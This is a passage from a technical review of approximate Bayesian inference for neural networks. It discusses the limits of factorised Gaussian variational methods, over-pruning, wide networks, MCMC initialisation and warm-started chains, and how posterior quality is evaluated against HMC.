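| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prior | Exact posterior | Factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
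| (1, −1), like the training data | 3.9 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| (1, 1), unlike the training data | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.195 |

The training data give no information about the output at (1, 1), so the exact posterior is as uncertain there as the prior. The factorised Gaussian is 20 times too confident at that point, and almost twice as uncertain as it should be at (1, −1).

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that this pattern is general in linear regression. The ratio of approximate to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1, so an approximation that is overconfident in one direction must be underconfident in another. In this example, the ratios are 1.95 and 0.05. If the prior has the same variance for every weight and the noise level is known, the approximation's predictive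 variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's.

They also constructed a case with many weights in which the factorised Gaussian is no less uncertain than the prior, even on inputs like the training data. This can happen when the data determine a sum of many weights precisely. Each weight contributes so little to the sum that, with the others fixed, the data barely constrain it. A factorised Gaussian then keeps each weight near its prior spread, and because it treats the weights as independent, their variances add and the sum stays uncertain.

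### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

In linear regression, the factorised Gaussian gets the mean right, and the errors in its uncertainty depend on the data. But for some neural networks, no choice of means and variances can give the right uncertainty.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, considered a fully connected network of any width with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Each weight has an independent normal distribution. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs whose connecting line passes through the origin, and let $r$ be a point on the line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

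$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

The bound also holds if the line is perpendicular to the plane where one input is zero and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, it can be at most 0.14 between them. Because the theorem covers every factorised Gaussian, a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove the bound.

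A network with three hidden units and fixed input weights shows why correlations matter:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + v_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Suppose the data fix the output at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ but leave it open in between. Setting $v_1 = t$, $v_2 = -2t$ and $v_3 = t$, with $t$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, produces tent-shaped functions that are zero at both data points and equal to $t$ at $x = 0$. The variance is therefore 0 at the data points and 1 at $x = 0$. This requires the contributions of $v_1$ and $v_2$ to cancel at $x = 1$, which cannot happen when the weights are independent. The variance is then $4\,\mathrm{Var}[v_1] + \mathrm{Var}[v_2]$ at $x = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}[v_1]$ at $x = 0$, so the variance at $x = 0$ is at most a quarter of the variance at $x = 1$.

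This limitation would not matter if exact inference shared it, so Foong and colleagues compared the approximation with two references, HMC and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and a Bayesian network approaches one as its width grows, given suitably scaled priors. For regression with normal noise, the Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula. With a network of 50 hidden units and a data set of two clusters, the two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than near the data. The factorised Gaussian was as confident between the clusters as at them.

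They then tested how this affects active learning on a ship propulsion data set with 14 inputs. They started with five random training examples, then added the example with the highest predictive variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table shows the resulting test errors, with random selection for comparison. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
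|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Factorised Gaussian, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With exact inference, selecting examples by uncertainty cuts the error by about a factor of three compared with random selection. With a factorised Gaussian and one hidden layer, it makes the error six times as large, because it never selects examples from the clusters closest to the origin. The gap between the two selection methods closes with four layers, partly because random selection gets worse with depth.

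### Can depth replace correlations?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that a deeper network can make up for the missing correlations. Adding a layer to the linear model above gives $f(x) = a\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, whose effective weights $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ share the factor $a$. If $a$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.23, the effective weights have a correlation of 0.95 even though $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent.

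Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network with at least three layers of weights, any two effective weights can be correlated. They also showed that three layers can reproduce Louizos and Welling's row-and-column covariance. A weaker version holds in a small region around each input for networks with piecewise linear activations, provided the activation is nonzero everywhere.

A more general result is that, in a network with two hidden layers, some factorised Gaussian gives predictions arbitrarily close to those of the true posterior if the second layer is wide enough. Foong and colleagues proved a similar result for the mean and variance of the predictions. In their construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean and another computes the desired standard deviation. That unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the right amount of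 spread at every input. All other weights have almost no variance.

These proofs show that a good factorised Gaussian exists, but not that maximising the ELBO finds it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a solution may have a very low ELBO because it needs great width and nearly noiseless weights. Experiments by Foong and colleagues suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In deeper networks, the fitted approximation was often about ten times too confident between the clusters. When they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty.

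Farquhar and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the restriction matters less in practice:

- **Small networks:** They sampled networks of about 1,000 weights with NUTS and fitted both a full and a factorised Gaussian to the samples. The factorised fit was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference nearly disappeared with depth. They deliberately looked at one mode at a time and measured distance between weight distributions, not predictions.
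- **Variational training:** On the small Iris data set, a full Gaussian beat a factorised one with one hidden layer, and the two performed about equally with more.
- **ImageNet:** Accuracy was similar with and without correlations. For a ResNet-152, a factorised Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for a version with some correlations. However, its calibration error was 0.057, about twice the other version's 0.028.

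Farquhar and colleagues call the differences on ImageNet marginal, which is fair for accuracy but not for calibration. Foong and colleagues point out that the two papers also use different criteria. High accuracy on ImageNet does not show that the predictions match those of the exact posterior, and it is weak evidence about uncertainty between clusters in a small regression problem. The theorems do not conflict, because the bound applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

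Shared factors can also be useful without extra depth. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and gives the entries of the thin matrices independent distributions. For a 512 by 512 weight matrix and thin matrices with eight columns, a mean and a variance per entry take about 16,000 numbers, compared with 524,000 for a factorised Gaussian on the full matrix. Weights that share a factor are correlated, but the product of the thin matrices cannot have rank above eight.

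### Over-pruning

Independence also changes which solution the ELBO favours. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a factorised Gaussian to a network with 50 hidden tanh units on a small data set of Boston house prices. In 39 of the 50 units, the posterior over the output weight concentrated at zero and the posterior over the incoming weights returned to the prior, so these units contributed nothing to the predictions.

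Pruning helps because it reduces the prior term. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so each hidden unit has 13 incoming weights. If each of these weights adds half a nat to the prior term in a useful unit, together they add 6.5 nats. In a pruned unit, the incoming weights match the prior exactly and add nothing. Only the output weight adds to the prior term, by about 4.1 nats if its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.01. Leaving the output weight at the prior would add nothing, but the unit's random output would then make the predictions noisy. Pruning reduces the prior term more when there are more inputs.

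If a unit's output weight is exactly zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the data fit, so their true posterior, given that zero, is also the prior. Pruning therefore makes the factorised Gaussian match the posterior closely in one small region, but the approximation misses the rest of the posterior.

Trippe and Turner tested whether the pruning was only an optimisation failure by generating data from a network with weights drawn from the prior and starting the means at the true weights. Pruning still occurred, though less with 100 observations than with five. With so few data, a correct posterior would be uncertain about most output weights instead of confident that they are zero.

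Trippe and Turner's comparison on six small regression data sets suggests that pruning also harms predictions. A Gaussian with one fixed variance, which cannot prune, often did better than one with learned variances. On the Boston data, the log-likelihood was −2.54 with fixed variances, −2.62 with learned variances, −2.89 with a full covariance within each layer and −2.27 with HMC. Noisier gradients may partly explain the poor result for the full covariance, since they could not use local reparameterisation there.

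Some researchers treat pruning as an advantage because it makes networks easier to compress. Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from a digit classifier, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner see such results as a symptom of the problem.

### Very wide networks ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that an extreme form of over-pruning is unavoidable in some networks. As the width grows, the predictions of the best factorised Gaussian converge to those of the prior, as if there were no training data. The exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which does fit the data.

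The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth under these conditions:

- The data set stays fixed while the width grows.
- The observation noise is normal with constant variance.
- The weights have independent standard normal priors, and each layer scales its output by one over the square root of the width.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and an extension covers the sigmoid function, which is odd apart from a constant.

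The argument is easiest to follow with one hidden layer of $M$ units. Since the weights are independent, the mean prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[v_m]\;\mathbb{E}[\phi_m(x)]$$

where $v_m$ is a unit's output weight and $\phi_m(x)$ its activation. If a unit's incoming weights follow the prior, positive and negative activations are equally likely and cancel on average. A unit therefore contributes to the mean only if both its incoming and its output weights have moved. Moving them increases the prior term, which leads to the bound

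$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{C_x}{\sqrt{M}}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

where $C_x$ depends only on the input. The KL divergence cannot exceed the improvement in data fit over the prior, because otherwise the prior itself would have a higher ELBO. That improvement has a limit that does not depend on the width, so the mean prediction shrinks to zero as $M$ grows.

With two observations, at −1 and +1, the fitted mean was within about 0.01 of the prior's for widths above 1,000. Test errors on two real data sets also rose with width. But the proven bounds are much too loose to cover ordinary networks. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for one hidden layer holds only at widths far above the square of the number of training examples, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

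The theorem does not extend to ReLU, which is not an odd function. Under the prior, a ReLU unit's average activation is positive and depends on the input. Whatever the width $M$, shifting every output weight by $1/\sqrt{M}$ changes the mean prediction by the same amount and adds only half a nat to the prior term. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a data set on which a very wide ReLU network does learn. On the two observations from the earlier test, however, the ReLU network stayed close to the prior, and on all their data sets wider ReLU networks fitted worse.

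Variational inference can score better in practice than these results suggest. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), whose experiments include very wide networks, it gave better uncertainty estimates overall than MCMC. But MCMC cannot fully explore the posterior of a deep network, so outperforming it does not show that an approximation is close to the exact posterior.

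### Can a smaller prior term solve this?

The usual remedy is to shrink the prior term, and some researchers base the amount on the size of the network. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) showed that in very wide networks with two layers of weights, the data term and the prior term balance only if the prior term scales with the ratio of observations to hidden units. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) instead multiplies the data term by the ratio of weights to training examples. This keeps the learned variance below the prior's in a regression model that is linear in its weights.

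Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out exactly what such rules can achieve in a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. They first proved an exact version of over-pruning. At the best factorised Gaussian, at most one hidden unit has nonzero means, however wide the network is. Beyond a certain width, none does. If the $d$ inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, that width is

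$$\left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{d}$$

for $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and least-squares coefficients $\beta$. With 40 examples, two inputs, a noise variance of 20 and coefficients of length 2, a network with more than eight hidden units ignores the data. If the noise variance is 1, the threshold rises to 3,200.

They then multiplied the prior term by a factor $T$ that shrinks as the width $M$ grows. The table shows the limits for one test input in their simulation, using the best constant where the constant affects the limit.

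| Factor on the prior term | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 1, or shrinking more slowly than $1/\sqrt{M}$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Between $1/\sqrt{M}$ and $1/M$ | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to $1/M$ | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Shrinking faster than $1/M$ | 2.05 | 0 |

The factor can be set to recover the correct mean or the correct variance, but not both. By the time the variance starts to fall, the mean has reached 2.05, the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. The published rules for choosing the factor make it proportional to $1/M$, so in this network they can at best recover the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa do not settle whether this also holds for nonlinear or deeper networks.

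These theorems all concern the best possible factorised Gaussian, which gradient descent may not reach. In the IVON experiments, the spreads of most weights barely changed from their starting values, so IVON's good results on large networks do not contradict the theorems.

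## How much do results depend on initialisation?

The starting point strongly affects the results of both MCMC and variational inference. Chains that start from random weights often never reach a region that fits the data, and badly initialised variational fits can fall back to the prior. Many researchers now start from trained weights, which avoids both failures. But the samples then come from near the starting point, and researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. The difficulty arises because the posterior has many modes, most of which are copies of one another.

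### Copies of the same mode

Swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two units in a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer sums the units' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The usual priors are the same for all weights in a layer, so the swap doesn't change the prior density either. The swapped weights therefore have the same posterior density as the originals, at a different point in weight space. A layer of $K$ units can be ordered in $K!$ ways, so each mode has $K!$ copies.

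Tanh units add a sign-flip symmetry. Since $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$, reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can flip independently, which multiplies the number of copies by $2^K$. The two-weight network from the first section has $K = 1$ and therefore two modes. A layer of 16 tanh units has about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ copies of each mode, and two layers of 64 units have more than $10^{216}$.

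ReLU units have no sign-flip symmetry, but multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. With a Gaussian prior this creates no extra modes, because the prior density is highest at a single value of $c$. If a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, changing both to 1 gives the same function and lowers the prior's penalty from 2.1 to 1 (for a prior standard deviation of 1).

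Averaging predictions over one copy gives the same result as averaging over all of them, because they all compute the same functions. But copies make samples harder to check, since two chains in different copies have different weights even if they agree on every prediction. In *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rochussen (2024) proposes fixing some weights at constant values so that units can no longer be swapped. This leaves one of the equivalent modes, and Rochussen reports that existing approximate methods then perform better.

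### Modes that predict differently

Other modes represent different explanations of the data. For example, a network with one tanh unit, an output weight and biases cannot fit the observations 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = 1$, because its output can only rise or only fall as $x$ increases. The best rising function outputs roughly 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at these points, and the best falling one outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both have a total squared error of 0.5, but at $x = 3$ the rising function predicts 0.5 and the falling one predicts 0.

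To move between the two explanations, a sampler must pass through weights that give a constant function across the data, which has a squared error of at least 0.67. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the likelihood there is about 4,000 times lower, so the sampler tends to stay on one side. The two explanations are mirror images with equal posterior probability, so the model average at $x = 3$ is about 0.25. A chain stuck in one mode predicts 0.5 or 0 and greatly understates the uncertainty.

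The number of functionally different modes in a real posterior depends on the data. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) presents an algorithm that removes the symmetric copies from a set of samples. In one small example, a single mode remained, which a local method such as the Laplace approximation should also find. In another, three modes remained, each with a visibly different function.

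Larger networks may have fewer separate modes than the factorial number of hidden-unit orderings suggests. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) reports that separate variational solutions can be joined by a straight line once the hidden units are reordered to match, and that the solutions along the line are still good approximations. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran ten chains on a seven-layer network. The chains stayed in separate regions in the first layer, moved around much more and overlapped in the middle layers, and concentrated again in the last. They conclude that a sampler may need to cover only the few distinct modes of the early layers, and they got good results with at most 12 chains.

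### Why chains from random weights get stuck

In 2025 work on microcanonical ensembles, Sommer and colleagues divide a sampler's error into three parts. Discretisation error comes from the finite step size, Monte Carlo error from the limited number of samples, and initialisation error from the chain's continued dependence on its starting point.

A simple chain shows how bias from the starting point differs from Monte Carlo error. The chain samples a standard normal distribution, keeping 99% of its current value at each step and adding fresh noise. If it starts 10 standard deviations from the centre and runs for 1,000 steps, the start shifts the estimated mean by 1.0, and the Monte Carlo error is about 0.45. Running 12 chains from the same point cuts the Monte Carlo error to 0.13 but leaves the shift at 1.0. Discarding 500 warm-up steps before collecting the 1,000 samples reduces the shift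 to less than 0.01. Warm-up works here because the influence of the start fades within a few hundred steps. In a neural network's posterior, that influence can last longer than it is practical to run the chain.

*Connecting the Dots* ran NUTS on small regression data sets and counted how many chains predicted better than linear regression, a very low bar. The table gives the share of successful chains on two of the data sets.

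| Hidden layers | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 2 units | 89% and 65% | 100% and 88% |
| One layer of 8 | 69% and 88% | 100% and 100% |
| Two layers of 16 | 0% and 6% | 92% and 97% |
| One layer of 64 | 8% and 17% | 56% and 53% |
| Three layers of 32 | 0% and 0% | 31% and 39% |

Sommer and colleagues call the failures "dying samplers", because the chains stop moving almost immediately and stay near where they started. Extending the warm-up from 10,000 steps to as many as 100,000 almost never helped.

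Part of the explanation is the scale of the outputs. Their prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 1, whatever the width of the layer. With five inputs of size 1 and no biases, a random draw from this prior gives a ReLU network with two layers of 16 an output with a standard deviation of about 18. With three layers of 32 it is about 143. The targets vary by only about 1, so a chain that starts from such a draw begins in a region of extremely low posterior density. A tanh unit outputs values between -1 and 1, so the corresponding standard deviations for tanh networks are at most 4 and 5.7.

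ReLU units also make it harder for a sampler to leave the region where it starts. A unit whose input is negative for every training example outputs zero for all of them, so the data provide no gradient to guide the sampler in moving the unit's incoming weights.

MCMC can work from randomly initialised weights, given enough computation. Izmailov and colleagues started their HMC chains on the ResNet-20 this way, and burn-in alone took about 3.5 million passes over the data per chain.

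### Chains that start from trained networks

*Connecting the Dots* proposes training several networks in the ordinary way, as for a deep ensemble, then starting one chain from each and pooling the samples. The prior stays the same, and with a single sample per chain the method is a deep ensemble.

Sommer and colleagues started chains from the members of a deep ensemble, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, the architecture that had failed almost completely with cold starts. A warm-up of 100 steps was now enough, compared with 10,000 for the best cold-started chains. Most of the gain in log-likelihood over the deep ensemble came from the first ten samples per chain. On an aerofoil noise data set, log-likelihood was 0.19 for the ensemble, 0.50 with ten samples per chain and 0.58 with 1,000. On a protein data set, it was −1.05, −0.78 and −0.75.

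The paper's results include an exception to its statement that no warm-started model did worse than linear regression. On a data set about the strength of concrete, the average error with 100 samples per chain was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for linear regression. The standard deviation across data splits was 0.71, so the error on at least one split was probably very large. With 1,000 samples per chain, the average error was 0.31.

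Sampling with NUTS still took far longer than training. In 2025, Sommer and colleagues replaced it with the full-data version of microcanonical Langevin dynamics, the constant-speed sampler described earlier. The procedure has a fixed budget:

1. Train an ensemble of networks, usually 12, and start one chain from each.
2. Run 40,000 warm-up steps to adapt the step size, which starts at the learning rate used in training. The sampler tolerates a larger energy error early on, to encourage exploration, and a smaller one later.
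3. Run 5,000 steps to estimate how wide the region is, and 5,000 more to estimate how quickly the samples become independent. These estimates determine how far the chain travels before its direction becomes random.
4. Run 10,000 sampling steps and keep every tenth, or every hundredth for larger networks.

Chains that start from good weights still need a long warm-up because the highest point of a posterior is not a typical draw from it. For a normal distribution over 400 independent weights, nearly all draws lie about 20 standard deviations from the peak, where the density is about $e^{-200}$ times its peak value. The region near the peak has too little volume to contain many draws, so a chain that starts there first has to move away.

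Each step takes two gradients, so a chain uses 120,000 gradients, about a ninth as many as NUTS. The table compares the two samplers on networks with two layers of 16 ReLU units. Both start from the same kind of trained ensemble, and the sampling times exclude training time.

| Data set | Log-likelihood: ensemble | NUTS | Microcanonical | Minutes: training | NUTS | Microcanonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
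| Aerofoil noise | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy use | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yachts | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

NUTS and the microcanonical sampler both clearly beat the deep ensemble on every data set. The microcanonical sampler has the best score on all of them, but its lead over NUTS on the concrete, protein and yacht data is no larger than the variation between data splits. It is eight to nine times faster than NUTS on the two largest data sets and slightly slower on the smallest.

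Starting the microcanonical sampler from trained networks is not enough to make it reliable. When Sommer and colleagues did this without their changes to the tuning, between 78% and 86% of the chains failed numerically, whereas none failed with the changes.

Results can also depend heavily on which trained network a chain starts from. On pictures of clothing, a small image classifier with 7,452 weights averaged 76.7% accuracy with a single chain and reached 88.5% with ten chains combined. If one chain had explored the whole posterior, adding nine more would have made little difference. For a network with 61,706 weights, the figures were 91.9% and 92.5%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

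Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that warm starts bias the samples. They also split each chain into four parts and compared the variation between parts with the variation within them. The resulting ratio should be close to 1, and common cutoffs are 1.01 and 1.1. The microcanonical chains did better than NUTS, but all their values stayed notably above both cutoffs, so by the usual standard the chains had not converged even within their own neighbourhoods.

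### Starting a variational fit

A variational fit needs a starting mean and a starting spread for every weight. Rossi, Michiardi and Filippone (2018), in *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models*, found that starting at the prior can prevent the fit from learning anything, even though it makes the prior term of the ELBO zero. They compared six ways of initialising a factorised Gaussian on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, using images of digits and CIFAR-10.

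| Starting means | Starting variances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, the same as the prior | Fell back to the prior |
| Zero | One over the number of inputs to the layer | Fell back to the prior |
| Zero | Two over the number of inputs plus outputs | Fell back to the prior |
| Random orthogonal matrix | One over the number of inputs | Learned |
| Orthogonal matrix, rescaled using the data | One over the number of inputs | Learned |
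| Fitted to the data layer by layer | Fitted to the data layer by layer | Learned, with the best results |

In all three failures, every mean started at zero. This probably led to failure because the labels affect a hidden weight's gradient only through the weights that follow it. If those weights are as likely to be positive as negative, their effects cancel on average, so the gradient for the hidden weight's mean contains no information about the labels. The gradient still pushes the fit to make the output less noisy, which it can do by ignoring the input.

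Rossi and colleagues initialise each layer by treating it as a Bayesian linear regression from its inputs to the labels. They solve the regression exactly on a small batch and use the solution as the layer's starting Gaussian. A five-layer network initialised this way passed 95% accuracy on digits in fewer than 1,000 steps. Initialisation alone was not enough for the largest networks, which had over a million weights, because the prior term dominated the objective. For these, they also had to adjust the prior's variances or phase in the prior term gradually.

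Another common approach is to train the network in the ordinary way, use the trained weights as the means, and start the spreads near zero. Small spreads preserve what the network has learned because they add little noise. For a unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 if each weight has a spread of 0.1, and 0.03 if each has a spread of 0.001. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* adapts the idea to weight matrices that are products of two thin matrices. It starts the means at the product closest to the trained matrix, so the data loss is already small when variational training begins.

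Starting with such small spreads puts the approximate posterior far from the ELBO's optimum. With a prior standard deviation of 0.447, each weight with a spread of 0.001 adds about 5.6 nats to the prior term. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the total is about 1,250 nats per image, so the objective strongly favours wider spreads. Practitioners therefore usually start with small spreads and increase the weight on the prior term from near zero during training. The final spreads then depend on their starting value and the length of training, as in the IVON experiments.

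*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) tests how the starting spread of the weight distributions affects results. Its networks keep ordinary weights and place distributions only on vectors that rescale the rows and columns of each layer's weight matrix. Larger starting spreads reduced accuracy but improved calibration, while log-likelihood stayed about the same. The paper recommends starting with spreads near zero because the gain in accuracy outweighs the small loss in calibration. It also suggests that this practice may be one reason Bayesian networks underperform, since spreads that start small may never grow to the right size.

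Better initialisation cannot correct the objective, however. Foong and colleagues showed in experiments that maximising the ELBO can remove the right uncertainty even when the fit starts with it.

### Ensembles from a shared checkpoint

Large models are usually fine-tuned from a single pretrained checkpoint, so the members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested whether ensembles still help in this case. Ensembles of image networks were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single models on wildlife camera photographs, satellite images and pictures of cells, even though their members shared a checkpoint and initially differed only in their last layers.

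Ensembling barely helped DistilBERT, a small transformer for text. In detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews, an ensemble was no more accurate than a single model trained with the same method, and almost never better calibrated.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they all converged to the same mode. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the image networks also started close together. The amount of training does not explain the difference either, since it was similar for the wildlife photographs (97,000 updates) and the comments (84,000). Seligmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the task and the architecture, and note that it may be specific to DistilBERT. Their result shows that a shared start can remove the benefit of an ensemble, so it is worth checking that fine-tuned copies of a model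 make different predictions.

### A neighbourhood or the whole posterior?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that warm-started sampling now takes about as long as training. The table of microcanonical results broadly supports this: sampling took between 0.9 and 2.3 times as long as training on five of the data sets and four times as long on the smallest. They also report that on the aerofoil data, a deep ensemble needed 35 networks and more time to match a single warm-started chain. The networks in both comparisons were tiny, but the mini-batch version of the sampler came similarly close to training time on a ResNet-18.

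Parity describes how long the chains run, not whether they have converged. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large Bayesian network with a realistic amount of computation, so sampling remains approximate. They argue that it is still a more flexible approximation than a factorised Gaussian and usually predicts better.

The objection to results that depend on initialisation is that they describe the region around the starting point, not the whole posterior. Suppose the posterior has two regions, one with 90% of the probability and one with 10%. Networks in the first region give a class a probability of 0.9, and networks in the second give it 0.2. The correct model average is 0.83. If ordinary training reaches each region half the time and the chains never leave, the pooled samples give 0.55. Drawing more samples from each chain or running more chains would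 not correct this, because the training algorithm, not Bayes' rule, determines how much weight each region gets.

Supporters of warm starts reply that local sampling loses less than this example suggests. In *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied much longer sampling runs than earlier work and argue that localised sampling is not inherently a disadvantage. Part of the argument is sound, since symmetric copies of a solution represent the same function and a chain loses nothing by missing them.

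The two sides also interpret disagreement between chains differently. Sommer and colleagues found that well-calibrated ensembles contained chains with substantially different predictions. They argue that convergence tests should not penalise this, because visiting different modes is essential. But if each chain had sampled the whole posterior, their predictions would differ only by Monte Carlo error. The disagreement is therefore direct evidence that the individual chains have not converged, even though it is useful for prediction.

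A chain can also look stable and agree with theory without having reached equilibrium. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, sampled fully connected ReLU networks trained to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They started from random weights and compared the samples with a theory of such networks. In networks with six or more hidden layers, 2.5 training examples per unit of width and a noise variance of 0.01, the training loss and test error at first fluctuated around steady values, as they would at equilibrium. Those values agreed with the theory and continued the trend from shallower networks. Then both dropped sharply and stayed at the new level.

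The false equilibrium could last for millions of updates, depending on the sampler. With NUTS, which moves much further per sample, it lasted a few hundred samples. Baglioni and colleagues checked the result with three other samplers, including one that uses no gradients, and all four reached the same final state. The drop also grew when they increased the width and the number of examples together, so it is not limited to small networks. A researcher who stopped before the drop would have seen steady chains that matched theory, but the posterior averages would have been wrong.

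These chains eventually moved to weights that fit the data better. A trained network might provide such weights from the beginning, so the trapping result supports warm starts as a way to avoid a bad region. It is also a reason not to trust a warm-started chain just because it looks stable for 10,000 steps, since some chains in this study took far longer to move.

The usual way of comparing samplers would not reveal such a problem. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), for example, starts every sampler at the same MAP solution to make the comparison fair. For the image networks, it also sets many small weights to zero before sampling and keeps them there while the sparse samplers run. This design shows which sampler best explores the area around that solution, but not whether any of them would have found the same region from a different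 starting point.

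## How is posterior quality measured?

Posterior quality is how closely an approximation matches the exact posterior, which Bayes' rule determines from the prior and likelihood. Test scores measure how well predictions match the data, so an approximation can score well without being close to the posterior. The exact posterior can itself predict badly if the prior suits the data poorly. An MCMC chain can also look stable without having reached the posterior. Researchers therefore compare predictions with those of a very long HMC run or, for variational methods, use the evidence $p(D)$ to estimate the distance to the posterior.

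### When a worse approximation scores better

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, tested eight approximate Bayesian methods, plus dropout and deep ensembles, on problems small enough to use HMC as the ground truth. Six of the eight fit an approximate distribution to the posterior, and the other two were SGLD and SGHMC.

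Yao and colleagues used four synthetic data sets, two for regression with one input and two for classification with two inputs, so that they could plot and inspect the predictions. For each type of task, one data set varied much less than is typical under the prior, and the other was typical under it. The regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and the classifiers had two layers of 10. HMC ran for 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps each. The researchers ran every other method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best log-likelihood on validation data.

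In the first regression task, the true function was $0.1x^3$, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The 80 training inputs lay between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, leaving a gap in the middle. The 200 test inputs covered the whole range. The table shows HMC and four of the ten methods. Probabilistic backpropagation updates a factorised Gaussian one training example at a time.

| Method | Error of the mean prediction | Log-likelihood | Average width of the 95% interval |
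|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (ground truth) | 0.18 | −0.42 | 3.09 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.12 | −0.25 | 2.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.14 | −0.27 | 2.12 |
| SGLD | 0.16 | −0.28 | 2.06 |
| SGHMC | 0.22 | −0.53 | 3.71 |

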